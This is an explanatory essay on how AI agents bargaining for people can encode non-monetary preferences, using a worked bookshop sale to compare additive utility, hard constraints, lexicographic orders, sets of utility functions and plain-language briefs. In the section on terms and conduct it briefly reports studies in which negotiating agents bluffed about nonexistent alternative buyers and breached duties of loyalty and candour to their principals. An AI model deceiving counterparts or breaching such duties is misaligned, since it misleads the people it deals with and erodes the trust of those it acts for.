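# Representing Non-Monetary Preferences When AI Agents Negotiate for People

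## Bargaining through an agent, and preferences that resist a price

In delegated negotiation, a person or organisation has someone else bargain for them. Estate agents, lawyers and purchasing managers have long done this work, and software now does some of it too, mostly using large language models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to settle small purchases with thousands of suppliers, and that a program bargains for individual sellers on the second-hand market Xianyu.

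The principal is the party that sends the agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as autonomous software that acts on behalf of human principals, and they include negotiating among its tasks. The counterpart is whoever bargains on the other side, a person or another agent.

A principal can easily tell an agent what price to seek by naming a figure and asking for that or better. But people also care about things they don't naturally state as a price, such as who gets what they sell, whether the other side feels cheated, and what the neighbours will think. These concerns are non-monetary preferences.

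### The sale of a bookshop

Ana is selling the bookshop that her late mother ran. She already has an offer of €85,000 from a buyer who sets no conditions. Her agent is now negotiating with a second buyer, who values the shop at €110,000. Besides the price, they have to settle whether the staff keep their jobs for a year and whether the shop keeps its name. Keeping the staff is worth €15,000 to Ana and would cost the buyer €6,000. Keeping the name is worth €8,000 to her and would cost the buyer €10,000.

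Negotiation researchers use the word "issue" for each item that a deal has to settle, so this sale has three issues. Commercial deals often have more. MIT IDE's *How MIT students taught AI agents to trade* describes a student-built marketplace in which an algorithm compares buyers and sellers on price, quantity, timing, location and quality, and lets two agents talk only if some deal could suit both.

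Whether a deal suits someone depends on what they would do without it. *Interest based negotiation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, explains that negotiation is ultimately a choice between accepting the offer and walking away. A party's reservation value is the worth of its best alternative, and the party should refuse anything below it. Ana's reservation value is 85. The buyer has no other shop in mind, so its gain from walking away is zero.

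To compare deals that differ on several issues at once, each side needs a utility function, a rule that gives every possible deal a number, with higher numbers for deals the party prefers. Write P for the price, let s be 1 if the staff stay and 0 if they go, and let n do the same for the name. Then

- Ana's value = P + 15s + 8n
- the buyer's gain = 110 − P − 6s − 10n

Ana should accept any deal worth at least 85 to her, which is not the same as any deal with a price of at least 85. The staff staying is worth 15 to her, so if they stay, she can accept a price as low as 70. An agent that treated 85 as the minimum price would reject an offer of 80 with the staff staying, even though that deal is worth 95 to her. The table gives the lowest price Ana should accept and the highest the buyer should pay under each combination of terms. The joint gain is the difference between the two prices.

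| Staff stay? | Name stays? | Ana's lowest price | Buyer's highest price | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 85 | 110 | 25 |
| Yes | No | 70 | 104 | 34 |
| No | Yes | 77 | 100 | 23 |
| Yes | Yes | 62 | 94 | 32 |

The price does not affect the joint gain because every euro Ana receives is a euro the buyer pays. Keeping the staff adds 15 and costs 6, which raises the joint gain by 9. Keeping the name adds 8 and costs 10, which lowers it by 2. The best arrangement therefore keeps the staff and drops the name, for a joint gain of 34.

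If the two sides split that gain equally, each gets 17 and the price is 87. Ana values the deal at 87 + 15 = 102, which is 17 above her alternative, and the buyer pays 87 for a shop that is worth 104 to it on those terms. The split need not be equal. Any price from 70 to 104 leaves both sides at least as well off as walking away, and the price they reach depends on skill, patience and what each side knows.

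Two negotiators who began with a different deal could reach this one by trading concessions. Suppose they have tentatively agreed on a price of 88, with the name kept and the staff let go, which gives Ana a value of 96 and the buyer a gain of 12. If the price stays the same but Ana gives up the name and the buyer keeps the staff, Ana's value rises to 103 and the buyer's gain to 16. Each side concedes on the issue it cares less about in return for a gain on the one it cares more about, a trade that negotiators call logrolling. A deal is Pareto-efficient when no change can improve it for one side without making the other worse off. The earlier deal was not Pareto-efficient, since the swap left both sides better off. In this example, every deal that keeps the staff and drops the name is Pareto-efficient, whatever its price.

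People often miss such swaps. De Dreu (2014), reviewing the psychology of negotiation, judges that deal-making is often not optimal, although agreements that benefit both sides are possible. This is partly because neither side can see the other's figures; Ana's agent does not know that the name costs the buyer 10 and the staff only 6. To discover the trade, at least one side has to say what matters to it, and doing so can reduce its own gain. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured this loss in simulated disputes and sales. A simple rule-following agent that negotiated carefully captured on average 70% of the gain open to it. When Liu added one sentence in which the agent stated its reservation value, its gain fell to zero, because the scripted counterpart then offered exactly that value and held to it. Liu made this counterpart harsher than today's language models, which often fail to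 exploit such a slip, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Ana's agent can help both sides find the 34 by saying that the staff matter more to her than the name. Adding that she would go down to 70 if the staff stay would invite the buyer to take all of it.

### What the agent has to go on

In older negotiating software, a programmer would have written Ana's utility function into the code. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) recount in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that such agents worked from explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans. A language model instead learns a great deal of general knowledge in training, but its user cannot simply enter a new fact and have the model keep it. The usual workaround is to put the fact in the prompt, the text the model receives before it acts, where it applies only for that session.

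An agent built on a language model has only the information about Ana that its prompt contains, plus whatever it can find out during the negotiation. In Liu's simulations, the prompt holds the task, some background facts and a mandate. The mandate sets out an offer good enough to accept without asking, a reservation value, and in some cases a document that needs the principal's approval or a fact the agent must not mention. Other prompts start from a conversation. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) turned interviews of under ten minutes into instructions for agents that traded employees' belongings. A short interview leaves out a lot. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a trial with books, the agent's ranking after a five-minute chat agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, while chance would give about half.

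An agent can also consult its user during the negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had their user's preferences in the prompt with agents that had to consult a user, played by another language model, over a private channel. Across seven bargaining games, the parties with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was not significant in the two games where the sides divide several kinds of goods and value them differently. Those games require an agent to spot swaps like the staff-for-name one as well as hold firm, so being able to consult a user seems to help with haggling more than with logrolling.

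The prompt also need not describe the principal accurately. Liang and Xu distinguish a firm's real cost of delay from the patience it writes into its agent's instructions. In their simulated supply contracts, the written patience strongly affected who got the larger share. Because the prompt is a set of instructions, a principal may have reasons to make it tougher than its own preferences.

But Ana probably wouldn't write a formula. She might say that she hopes the staff will be all right and that it would mean a lot if the name stayed. Nobody could work out the 15 and 8 from that, or even be sure which of the two matters more to her. An agent given only "85" would have no reason to bring up the staff.

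### Why some preferences resist a price

The calculation above assumed that Ana could supply the numbers. That assumption is doubtful for at least four kinds of non-monetary preference: reputation, relationships, fairness and sacred values.

Reputation is hard to price mostly because its effects are hard to forecast. If word gets round the town that Ana sold her mother's shop and let the staff go, it will hurt her later dealings with people who had no part in the sale. That harm is real, and some of it may even be financial, but it falls outside the contract and nobody can say when it will come. Any figure Ana put on it would be a guess.

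A relationship with the counterpart also brings benefits later. Suppose Ana goes on renting the flat above the shop and the buyer becomes her landlord. Goodwill between them would then help her in every future repair and rent review, none of which is part of today's negotiation. Goodwill is also difficult to price because hard bargaining over today's price can use it up. An agent whose job ends when the contract is signed will not be there for the rent review. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *Computers that negotiate on our behalf*, named a long-term perspective as one of three things automated negotiators needed, along with accurate representation of their users and those users' trust.

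Fairness cannot be priced as a separate issue, because it concerns how the other side's share compares with one's own, or how the parties reached the deal. At a price of 95 with the staff kept, Ana would gain 25 and the buyer 9. If that gap bothers her, an extra euro is worth less than a euro to her, and how much less depends on the buyer's gain, which she cannot observe. The efficient deal at 87 looks lopsided on money alone, since Ana gets 2 more than her other offer while the buyer gets a shop worth 110 for 87. But when keeping the staff is counted for both sides, both gain 17. A concern for procedure is even harder to price, since two identical contracts can differ in whether one side bluffed to get the deal.

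Sacred values are the hardest case because pricing them is itself harmful. A sacred value is something a person believes must not be exchanged for money or other ordinary goods. Gibson's *Making Sense of the Sacred* contrasts such values with things people do trade, such as a fine view that a homeowner gives up for a developer's money. Religious convictions and ethical standards are part of who a person is and are hard to treat as commodities. Economists and psychologists call a proposal to exchange a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off. On this account, asking "how much would you take to drop the name?" is not a neutral way to measure a preference, because some sellers would find the question insulting and see answering it as a small betrayal.

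*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) offers an explanation for why these values are hard to represent with numbers. In its theory, protected values express absolute rules about actions, whereas a utility function scores consequences. The theory predicts that people will be insensitive to quantity, so that breaking faith with one employee seems about as bad as breaking faith with five. It also predicts that people will care about their own part in an act, beyond its result. Ana may refuse to sell the name herself, for example, yet feel no duty to stop a later owner from changing it. This second property is hard to apply when she delegates, because it is not obvious whether an offer made by her software counts as her own act.

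People show a milder form of the same reluctance in ordinary shopping. *The price of not putting a price on love* found that when people buy things that symbolise love, they search less for lower prices and are less willing to negotiate. The reluctance appeared only when love and money were both involved; when either was absent, people weighed costs and benefits as usual. Software feels no awkwardness about haggling over a wedding ring, so an agent could help buyers who only want to avoid haggling themselves, but not those who want no haggling at all.

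An agent cannot tell from the item alone which kind of preference a seller has. One seller might value the shop's name for its local reputation, and another might value it as a pleasant memory, worth 8 and no more. For a third, it might be the last thing left of her mother and not for sale. All three could tell an agent to "please try to keep the name", but the right deal would differ. The agent should let the name go if it really is worth 8 to the seller, but doing so would be a serious failure, however good the price, if the name is sacred to her.

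### Terms and conduct

Some non-monetary preferences concern the terms of a deal. The preferences about the staff and the name are examples, since a lawyer can write them into the contract and Ana can check later whether the buyer complied. Others concern how the agent behaves while it bargains. One participant in Project Deal, who would be trading with colleagues, wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", which no contract clause can guarantee.

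A utility function over deals cannot express a preference about how the agent negotiates. It assigns one number to each deal, so two negotiations that end in the same contract get the same score, even if the agent was courteous in one and lied in the other. Psychologists use the term subjective value for how a negotiator feels afterwards about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. This covers what the function leaves out and some of what it includes.

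The gap matters in practice because an agent's results may not reveal how it behaved. Pan and colleagues found that agents with a user to consult misbehaved towards their counterparts about twice as often as those without one, for instance by threatening to turn to other buyers in a game that had none. This misbehaviour did not correlate with the agents' earnings, so a principal who looked only at the payouts would not have noticed it. Under the law of agency, a human agent owes the principal loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candour and diligence, and Liu checks the record of each negotiation for breaches of such duties. Across 17 language models, the agent breached at least one of the duties that Liu tested in 48% of the agreements. A principal like Ana may also have wishes about how her agent treats the buyer, but the law does not make these part of the agent's duties by default.

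Ana therefore has to give her agent more than a price, and some of what it needs may not be a number. Evidence is needed to show which of her preferences she can state as figures, which need another form, and whether an agent given them in either form will act on them when a counterpart offers money.

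## Formal ways to encode non-monetary preferences

Ana could describe her preferences to her agent as a weighted sum, a list of conditions, a ranking of the issues, several utility functions, or ordinary sentences. Each encoding requires different information from her, and the agent might accept an offer under one that it would refuse under another.

Adding one more item to the example makes the differences clearer. The shop's back office holds Ana's mother's diaries, which the buyer would like to display, but Ana will not sell them. She could also lose them by accident, because the buyer wants the keys on the day of signing, before she has cleared the office, and its builders might throw a box away. So the agent may receive an offer to buy the diaries, or a contract that only puts them at risk. All figures are again in thousands of euros.

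### Additive utility

Ana's formula in the bookshop example, P + 15s + 8n, is an additive multi-attribute utility function, a tool of decision analysis that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a well-known textbook of 1976. Its general form is

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

where each v scores one issue from 0 (the worst outcome in play) to 1 (the best) and each w is that issue's weight. The principal supplies the scores and the weights. The agent works out the total for each possible deal and pushes for high ones, and it can use the weights to logroll.

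A weight is meaningful only relative to a range of possible outcomes. If the price could be anywhere from 60 to 110, Ana's weights for price, staff and name are 50, 15 and 8, so price makes up 68% of the total. Once the parties have narrowed the price to between 85 and 95, its weight drops to 10 and its share to 30%, although Ana's preferences haven't changed. A principal who tells an agent that price is "70% of what matters" gives it very little information without also giving the price range.

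Adding up the issues also requires mutual preferential independence. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* explains that this means trade-offs among any subset of the attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. Ana's preferences could easily violate this condition. Suppose she would give up 8 to keep the name over the door while her mother's staff still work there, but nothing once they have gone, because the name would then be a pretence. No set of three weights can describe that preference. In a deal that doesn't keep the staff, an agent using the weight of 8 might accept a price cut of 7 in return for a promise to keep the name, which she wouldn't value. She could repair the formula by counting the name only if the staff stay, giving P + 15s + 8sn, or by treating staff and name as a single issue with four outcomes. But such repairs quickly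 add questions for her to answer, since ten interlocking yes-or-no issues have 1,024 combinations.

Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that the totals put the deals in the right order. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points to published applications that justify an additive function by independence alone and omit the further assumptions about strength of preference. The right order is enough to decide whether one offer beats another. But an agent that aims to split the gains equally, or that gives up a sure deal for a chance of a better one, also needs the differences between totals to be meaningful.

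People rarely know their weights. *Even swaps*, by Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, describes one way to find them, called the even swap. Aalto University's *Smart Choices* summarises the basic step as making two alternatives equal in one attribute and compensating for the change in another. Suppose Ana is comparing two deals. The first has a price of 90, keeps the staff and drops the name. The second has a price of 98, loses the staff and keeps the name.

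1. Take the staff out of the first deal and ask what price would make up for it. She says 105, which puts the staff at 15.
2. Take the name out of the second deal and ask the same question. She says 106, which puts the name at 8.
3. The deals now differ only in price, and the second is better by 1.

The method replaces an abstract question about importance with concrete ones about contracts. The result can still be fragile, since the other deal would have won if she had said 107 in the first step. The method also depends on her being willing to answer, and Ana would probably end the conversation if asked what price would make up for the diaries.

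Her agent's programmer might then choose a weight large enough to mean "never" and add 1,000 to the value of any deal in which she keeps the diaries. That agent would sell them to anyone who raised the price by 1,001. No buyer of a small bookshop will offer that much, but the weight also affects how the agent treats risk. If handing over the keys early creates a 1% chance of losing the diaries, the formula lowers the deal's value by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the agent would agree to it for an extra 11. Ana might agree to that too, but nobody has asked her, and the programmer did not choose the 1,000 with risk in mind.

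Raising the weight to 1,000,000 makes things worse, because a one-in-ten-thousand risk would then carry a penalty of 100, about three times the joint gain of 34. The agent would abandon a good sale over a danger that Ana ignores every day.

### Hard constraints

A hard constraint is a condition every deal must meet, whatever the counterpart offers in return. Ana only has to state a test that a contract can pass or fail. The agent discards the contracts that fail and picks the best of the rest by the usual formula. If the test is that Ana keeps the diaries, the agent refuses an offer of 1,001 just as it refuses an offer of 1.

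The test does not specify how to handle risk. If it covers only what the contract transfers, a contract with early handover of the keys passes, and the agent will accept any danger to the diaries for one more euro. If it requires certainty that Ana keeps the diaries, no contract passes. A ceiling on the risk, say 1%, avoids both results, but the agent then ignores a risk of 0.9% and rejects a risk of 1.1% whatever the price. Ana could add a penalty for risks below the ceiling, but that would reintroduce a weight.

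Constraints can also conflict. Suppose Ana insists on a price of at least 95 and on keeping both the staff and the name. This buyer should pay at most 94 if both are kept, so no deal satisfies all three conditions, and the agent cannot tell from the list which one she would relax.

Treating an ordinary preference as a constraint can also reduce or eliminate the joint gain. If keeping the name is worth 8 to Ana, insisting on it lowers the joint gain with this buyer only from 34 to 32. With another buyer, for whom keeping the name means a loss of 45 instead of 10, insisting on it would prevent the sale, even though a deal without the name would still produce a joint gain of 34.

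### Lexicographic order

A principal who can't supply numbers may still know which issue comes first. With a lexicographic order, the agent compares deals on the top issue and moves to the next only if they tie, the way a dictionary orders words by their letters. Ana might put the safety of the diaries first, then the price, then the staff and then the name.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses the same idea under the philosopher James Griffin's term "trumping", in which any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. This gives the right answer when someone offers cash for the diaries, but an absurd one when options differ only slightly in risk. If one contract has a price of 87 and a 0.010% chance of losing the diaries, and another has a price of 62 and a 0.009% chance, the agent picks the second, giving up €25,000 to cut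 the risk by one in a hundred thousand. At a weight of 1,000, the same cut would be worth €10. Because exact ties in risk are rare, price would almost never affect the agent's choice.

No single utility function can reproduce this order when both risk and price vary continuously. Each level of risk would need its own interval of utility values to rank the prices, and the number line can't contain uncountably many non-overlapping intervals.

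Griffin also describes a milder relation, "discontinuity", in which once there is enough of one value, another outranks any further amount of it. Ana could say that the price comes first until the deal beats her other offer, and that the diaries' safety comes first after that. This protects her reservation value, but the agent would still give up any amount of money above it for a tiny reduction in risk.

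A natural repair is to ignore differences in risk smaller than one percentage point, but that can make the agent's preferences circular. Take three contracts with risks of 0%, 0.6% and 1.2% and prices of 80, 90 and 100. The agent prefers the second to the first because their risks count as equal and the second has a higher price. It prefers the third to the second for the same reason. But it prefers the first to the third because their risks differ by more than one point. Fixed bands, such as 0–1% and 1–2%, would prevent this, but then no price could make up for an increase in risk from 0.99% to 1.01%.

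### Incomplete preferences

The encodings so far assume that, for any two deals, Ana either prefers one or finds them equally good. Decision theorists call this assumption completeness. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its axioms, had doubts about completeness. Robert Aumann, who in 1962 worked out the first systematic theory without it, found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning as a standard for how people ought to choose.

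Suppose Ana says that keeping the name is worth somewhere between 4 and 12 to her and she can't be more exact. Instead of settling on 8, the agent can hold a set of utility functions, one for each weight in that range. It treats deal x as at least as good as deal y only if every function in the set gives x at least as high a number:

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for all u in U

The table applies this rule to a choice between two offers that both keep the staff. One has a price of 87 without the name, and the other has a lower price with it.

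| Price with the name kept | Difference from 87 without it, if the name is worth 4 | The same, if it is worth 12 | Verdict on keeping the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | −9 | −1 | Worse |
| 80 | −3 | +5 | No ranking |
| 81 | −2 | +6 | No ranking |
| 84 | +1 | +9 | Better |

The middle rows show how having no ranking differs from being indifferent. If Ana were indifferent between 80 with the name and 87 without it, she would prefer 81 with the name to 87 without it, but she still can't rank those two. When the functions disagree, the agent has to ask her or keep the deal already on offer.

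In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that such sets can represent a very wide class of incomplete preferences, including preferences over risky prospects. Apart from some technical restrictions on the prizes, the result requires preferences to satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them. Continuity means that a preference that holds all along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit.

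They also worked out when two sets of functions represent the same preferences. Rescaling a function, adding a constant to it, or including a blend of functions already in the set doesn't change the preferences represented. Ana's agent therefore needs to check only the weights 4 and 12.

It would be simpler to give the agent the midpoint of 8, but that would hide the fact that Ana is undecided within a range. Aumann looked for a single function that never contradicts the preferences a person does have. A 2002 draft of the proof, *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, objects that nobody can tell from such a function where the person was undecided. An agent using 8 would move from 87 without the name to 80 with it, for an apparent gain of 1, and Ana would never learn that her preferences hadn't settled the choice.

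The set of functions also resolves a puzzle about risk that the philosopher Caspar Hare raised. Ana can't rank L, the deal at 87 without the name, against N, the deal at 80 with the name. She has two offers, and under each, the contract she gets depends on a council ruling on shop signs that is equally likely to be yes or no. The first offer gives her L plus 1 if the council says yes and N plus 1 if it says no. The second gives her N for a yes and L for a no. Whichever way the council rules, she can't rank the first offer's contract above the second's. Yet the first offer gives her the same chances of the same contracts, with 1 more in each. Hare argued that a person in this position should take the first offer, and the set of functions supports that choice because the first offer's expected value is 1 higher under every function.

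In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) argues that an agent that maximises a weighted sum cannot recognise a hard choice, since the sum always produces a winner or a tie. Listing the Pareto-efficient options doesn't identify hard choices either, because two efficient options may be equal or unrankable, or one may be plainly preferable. Wang instead proposes an agent with several reward models whose weights differ slightly. The agent acts when all the models rank the same option first and treats the choice as hard when they conflict. Wang did not set out to test this conceptual proposal, and expects such an agent to be slower and more expensive.

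For the diaries, Ana's agent could use just two functions, with d as the chance that she keeps them:

- u₁ = P + 15s + 8n + 50d
- u₂ = d

Money never raises u₂, so no price will lead the agent to sell. Using both functions also avoids the absurd trade that the lexicographic order produced. To reduce the risk by one percentage point, the agent will pay up to 0.5 without consulting Ana, because the trade then lowers neither function, and it must consult her before paying more. But accepting even a one-in-a-million increase in risk lowers u₂, so the agent must refer every such increase to her, and she may tire of the questions.

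The result also depends on where the bargaining starts. Suppose the draft contract covers "the shop and all its contents", including the diaries, and the buyer offers to exclude them in exchange for a price cut of 60. Accepting would lower u₁, so the two functions disagree. An agent that can't reach Ana and keeps the current terms will leave the diaries in the sale, even though its rule was meant to protect them.

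### Plain-language instructions

A person using an agent built on a language model will usually state preferences in ordinary sentences. Ana can write "My mother's diaries are not for sale" in a few seconds, and the sentence covers proposals that her formulas miss. The buyer might ask for a ten-year loan of the diaries, or for the right to scan and publish them. Both would pass a test that checks only who owns the diaries. A model that has learned from human writing why people keep a parent's diaries may recognise that Ana would object.

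Bădică and colleagues describe the trade-off by comparing language models with older expert systems. An engineer could trace an expert system's reasoning step by step, but the system failed on questions its rules didn't cover. Language models can handle unforeseen questions, but their knowledge is implicit in billions of numerical connections, and natural language is prone to ambiguity.

The weights in a plain-language brief are therefore implicit. Ana's sentence contains no figure for a 1% risk, and whether the agent accepts that risk may depend on the model's training, the rest of the prompt and partly on chance. Wang notes that developers use scalar reward models to balance a model's objectives in training, so Ana may never have chosen the trade-offs behind its answers.

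Because she can't read the agent's weights from the prompt, she could test for them before the negotiation. She could show the agent pairs of invented contracts, one with early handover and one without, and raise the price until it changes its answer. This is an even swap, with the agent answering instead of the principal. It reveals the agent's weights in those examples, though the agent may behave differently under pressure from a real counterpart.

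Wang argues against using the model's own uncertainty to decide when to consult Ana. Its output probabilities may be evenly spread between two deals because the choice is hard, but they are just as even when the deals are equally good or the model lacks information. An agent that relied on this signal would bother her about ties.

A condition stated only in the prompt is not strictly a hard constraint, because the model may fail to follow it. Ana gets a firmer guarantee if separate software checks the final contract and blocks it if it would transfer the diaries. The agent can then use the sentences in its prompt to interpret unusual proposals, a formula to weigh the price, staff and name, and the software check to protect the diaries.

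### Formulas for fairness and relationships

Ana's functions so far depend only on what she gets, so none of them can represent a concern for fairness. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt added the other side's gain. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when they bargain one to one. They showed that the pattern makes sense if some people care about equity. For two parties, with gains x for oneself and y for the other, their function is

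U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The parameter α measures how much a person dislikes having less than others, and β measures how much they dislike having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1, and no larger than α.

At a price of 95 with the staff kept, Ana gains 25 and the buyer 9. Her utility is 25 − 16β, compared with 17 for an equal split, so she prefers the equal split only if β exceeds 0.5. The same threshold applies at every price above 87, because each euro she gives up costs her one euro and narrows the gap by two. With β at 0.6, the agent should therefore give money back until the gains are equal, and with β at 0.4 it should keep every euro. A seller who wants to be a little generous needs a different formula, such as one in which the penalty grows faster than the gap.

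Dislike of being behind also changes when she should walk away. With α at 0.5, a price of 75 gives her a gain of 5 and the buyer 29, so her utility is 5 − 0.5 × 24 = −7, below the zero she gets by walking away. Her lowest acceptable price with the staff kept rises from 70 to 78.5. She would turn down prices between 70 and 78.5, even though she would gain from them, because the buyer would gain so much more.

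The agent has to know the buyer's gain to use the formula, but the buyer has a reason to understate it. Suppose the buyer claims to value the shop at 100 instead of 110. An agent aiming for equal gains would then settle at 82 instead of 87. Ana would gain 12 and the buyer 22, but the agent would report the split as fair.

The principal must also say which gains count. An agent that compared only money would aim for 97.5, the midpoint between Ana's 85 and the buyer's 110. If the buyer keeps the staff, Ana gains 27.5 at that price and the buyer gains 6.5.

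Relationships bring in time as well as the other party. If dealings with the buyer after the sale are worth R to Ana, and a concession of c today raises the chance of keeping them from p₀ to p₁, then the concession pays when

(p₁ − p₀) × R > c

Suppose a good relationship with the buyer as her landlord is worth 40 to Ana over the years. A concession of 3 is worth making if it raises the chance of keeping that relationship by more than 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5 percentage points. Raising the chance from 60% to 70% has an expected value of 4, a net gain of 1, while raising it only to 65% has an expected value of 2, a net loss of 1.

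Ana might be able to estimate the 40, but the change in probability is much harder to judge, because the buyer can easily promise to remember a favour. The formula still limits how much she should concede for goodwill in total. If the chance starts at 60%, no series of favours can raise it by more than 40 percentage points, so all the concessions together should not exceed 16. An agent that judged each favour separately and believed each promise could concede well over 16.

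### The dispute over incommensurability

If the landlord were also Ana's friend, she might find this calculation offensive. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought such a reaction was part of what friendship is. In his example, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month and responds with indignation. Raz thought companionship and money are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more, which would make anyone who chose money unreasonable. In his view, people who don't believe the two are incommensurable make no mistake, but they aren't capable of that kind of relationship.

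The philosopher Ruth Chang (2001) rejects the argument in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*. She points out that someone who judges a friendship to be worth more than one dollar is surely still a friend. Also, if the friendship can't be measured in money, the money can't be measured in friendship either, so believing the two are incommensurable can't express a higher regard for the friend.

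Chang notes that an ordinary ranking could produce the same refusals. A person might think it best to avoid a naked exchange of friendship for money, second best to have the friendship, and third best to have the money. This person would refuse both to sell a friendship and to buy one. Raz concedes that such a ranking fits people's choices but denies that it represents how they value their friends.

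Ana's agent doesn't need to know who is right about that, because both accounts imply that it should refuse a cash offer for the diaries. Raz's distinction between direct and indirect exchange, which Chang discusses, is more useful. Many people would give up a friendship by moving away for a better-paid job, though they would never take a payment to end it. Most wouldn't accept a lump sum for exposure to a carcinogen, but many accept higher wages for work that involves it. Ana might likewise refuse any cheque for the diaries and still hand over the keys early for a better price. If so, she needs both a hard constraint on the sale and a separate instruction about risk, because no single number can replace both.

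Chang (2002) gives a different account of hard choices in *The Possibility of Parity*, arguing that two things can be "on a par" as well as better, worse or equally good. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been more creative than the other, but they don't seem equally creative either, since a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly be more creative than Michelangelo. Yet Mozart was plainly more creative than a bad sculptor. If we imagine a chain of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, from the bad one up to Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one small step makes comparison with Mozart impossible. So Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable in a fourth way.

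In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with", much as the puzzle about removing grains from a heap relies on the vagueness of "heap". Other philosophers think that in a hard case either one option is better or the two are equal, but we don't know which.

These views imply different actions for the agent when its utility functions disagree. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that tossing a coin is permissible when options are uncertain, indeterminate or truly incomparable, but not when they are on a par, in which case a person has to commit to one of them. If 87 without the name and 80 with it are on a par for Ana, her agent should ask her to choose. The Cherwell interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) says that forcing such options into a ranking distorts people's values, and that at scale this distortion becomes misalignment.

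Wang agrees that agents should be able to recognise hard choices, but not that people must settle them all. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, and an agent that has to act fast can't stop to ask. Selling a shop takes weeks, so Ana's agent has time to ask about the name, but asking about every small wording change in the contract would be unreasonable.

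A single choice can't show that someone has a stable rate for trading money against other things they value. Economists typically reply that people price such things whether they admit it or not. If Ana accepts a 1% risk to the diaries for an extra 10, she has acted as if they were worth at most 1,000, so an agent might as well use that rate. But Wang points out that someone who picks Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked arbitrarily, or formed the preference while deliberating. The theory that infers preferences from choices also assumes completeness at the start, so its results can't be evidence for completeness.

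The economists' reply is stronger when there are many choices. Suppose Ana accepts a 1% risk for 10 but refuses a 0.5% risk for 8. The first choice implies that the diaries are worth at most 1,000 to her, and the second that they are worth at least 1,600. Taking two risks like the second instead of the first would earn her 16 for about the same total risk. An agent that makes hundreds of small decisions about risk for the same principal should therefore apply a consistent rate, even if the principal would never sell outright at that rate.

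Another objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose Ana's agent holds a deal at 87 without the name, and may swap it for any deal that is not worse.

1. The buyer offers 80 with the name. The functions disagree, so the agent swaps.
2. The buyer then offers 86 without the name. The functions disagree again, so the agent swaps back.

The agent's rule allowed both swaps, yet Ana is back where she started with €1,000 less, and the buyer can repeat the swaps.

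The agent could avoid this by keeping the deal on the table unless every function favours a change, because it would never make the first swap. But the outcome would then depend on the first draft, as it did with the diaries. John Broome's answer is less restrictive. In Broome's view, someone who chooses law over music has also rejected any worse career in music, and should stick to that unless they disown the earlier choice. Software can easily follow this by recording the deals it has given up and refusing any deal that every function ranks below one of them. The agent could then accept 80 with the name, but it would refuse 86 without it because it had already given up 87.

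Nien-hê Hsieh and Chang answer the objection by appealing to how a choice affects the chooser. Hsieh argues that someone who constantly switches misunderstands what makes an option such as a career worth choosing, and that a choice may change the chooser's preferences in favour of the chosen option. Chang holds that a person who commits to one of two options on a par creates a new reason to stay with it. If Ana decides that the shop will keep her mother's name, the name may matter more to her than it did before. Her agent would then need new instructions, because the old range of 4 to 12 would no longer describe her preferences.

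## What theory predicts when the agent is not told a preference

Suppose Ana asks her agent for the highest price it can get, sets her other offer of 85 as the minimum, and forgets to mention the staff. (Figures are still in thousands of euros.) The staff will almost certainly lose their jobs, because the buyer prefers a deal without the staff clause and the agent is indifferent to it.

### A sale on price alone

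The agent's utility function is now P. For any deal that keeps the staff, the buyer can offer to pay 1 more to remove the staff clause, since letting them go would save it 6. The agent counts this as a gain of 1, while the buyer gains 5 and Ana loses 14. So no deal that keeps the staff will last if both sides keep looking for improvements.

How much Ana receives for giving up the clause depends on when the buyer raises it. If the two sides settle everything at once and split the gain they can see equally, the price without the clause is 97.5, halfway between 85 and 110. With the clause it would have been 94.5, halfway between 85 and 104. Ana therefore gets 3 for something worth 15 to her. If the buyer instead agrees on 94.5 with the staff kept, and only then asks to drop the clause, the agent has no reason to refuse and Ana gets nothing for it.

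The table compares the sale at 97.5 with the even split that an agent would reach if it knew about the staff.

| | Agent knows about the staff | Agent knows only about price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 87 | 97.5 |
| Staff stay? | Yes | No |
| Value to Ana | 102 | 97.5 |
| Ana's gain over her other offer | 17 | 12.5 |
| Buyer's gain | 17 | 12.5 |

Price-only bargaining leaves each side 4.5 worse off, yet judging the agents by price would rank the worse deal 10.5 higher. This error grows with the strength of the preference. If keeping the staff were worth 40 to Ana, an informed agent would sell for 74.5, a deal she would value at 114.5. The price-only agent would still sell for 97.5, leaving Ana 17 worse off even though her agent would appear to have done 23 better.

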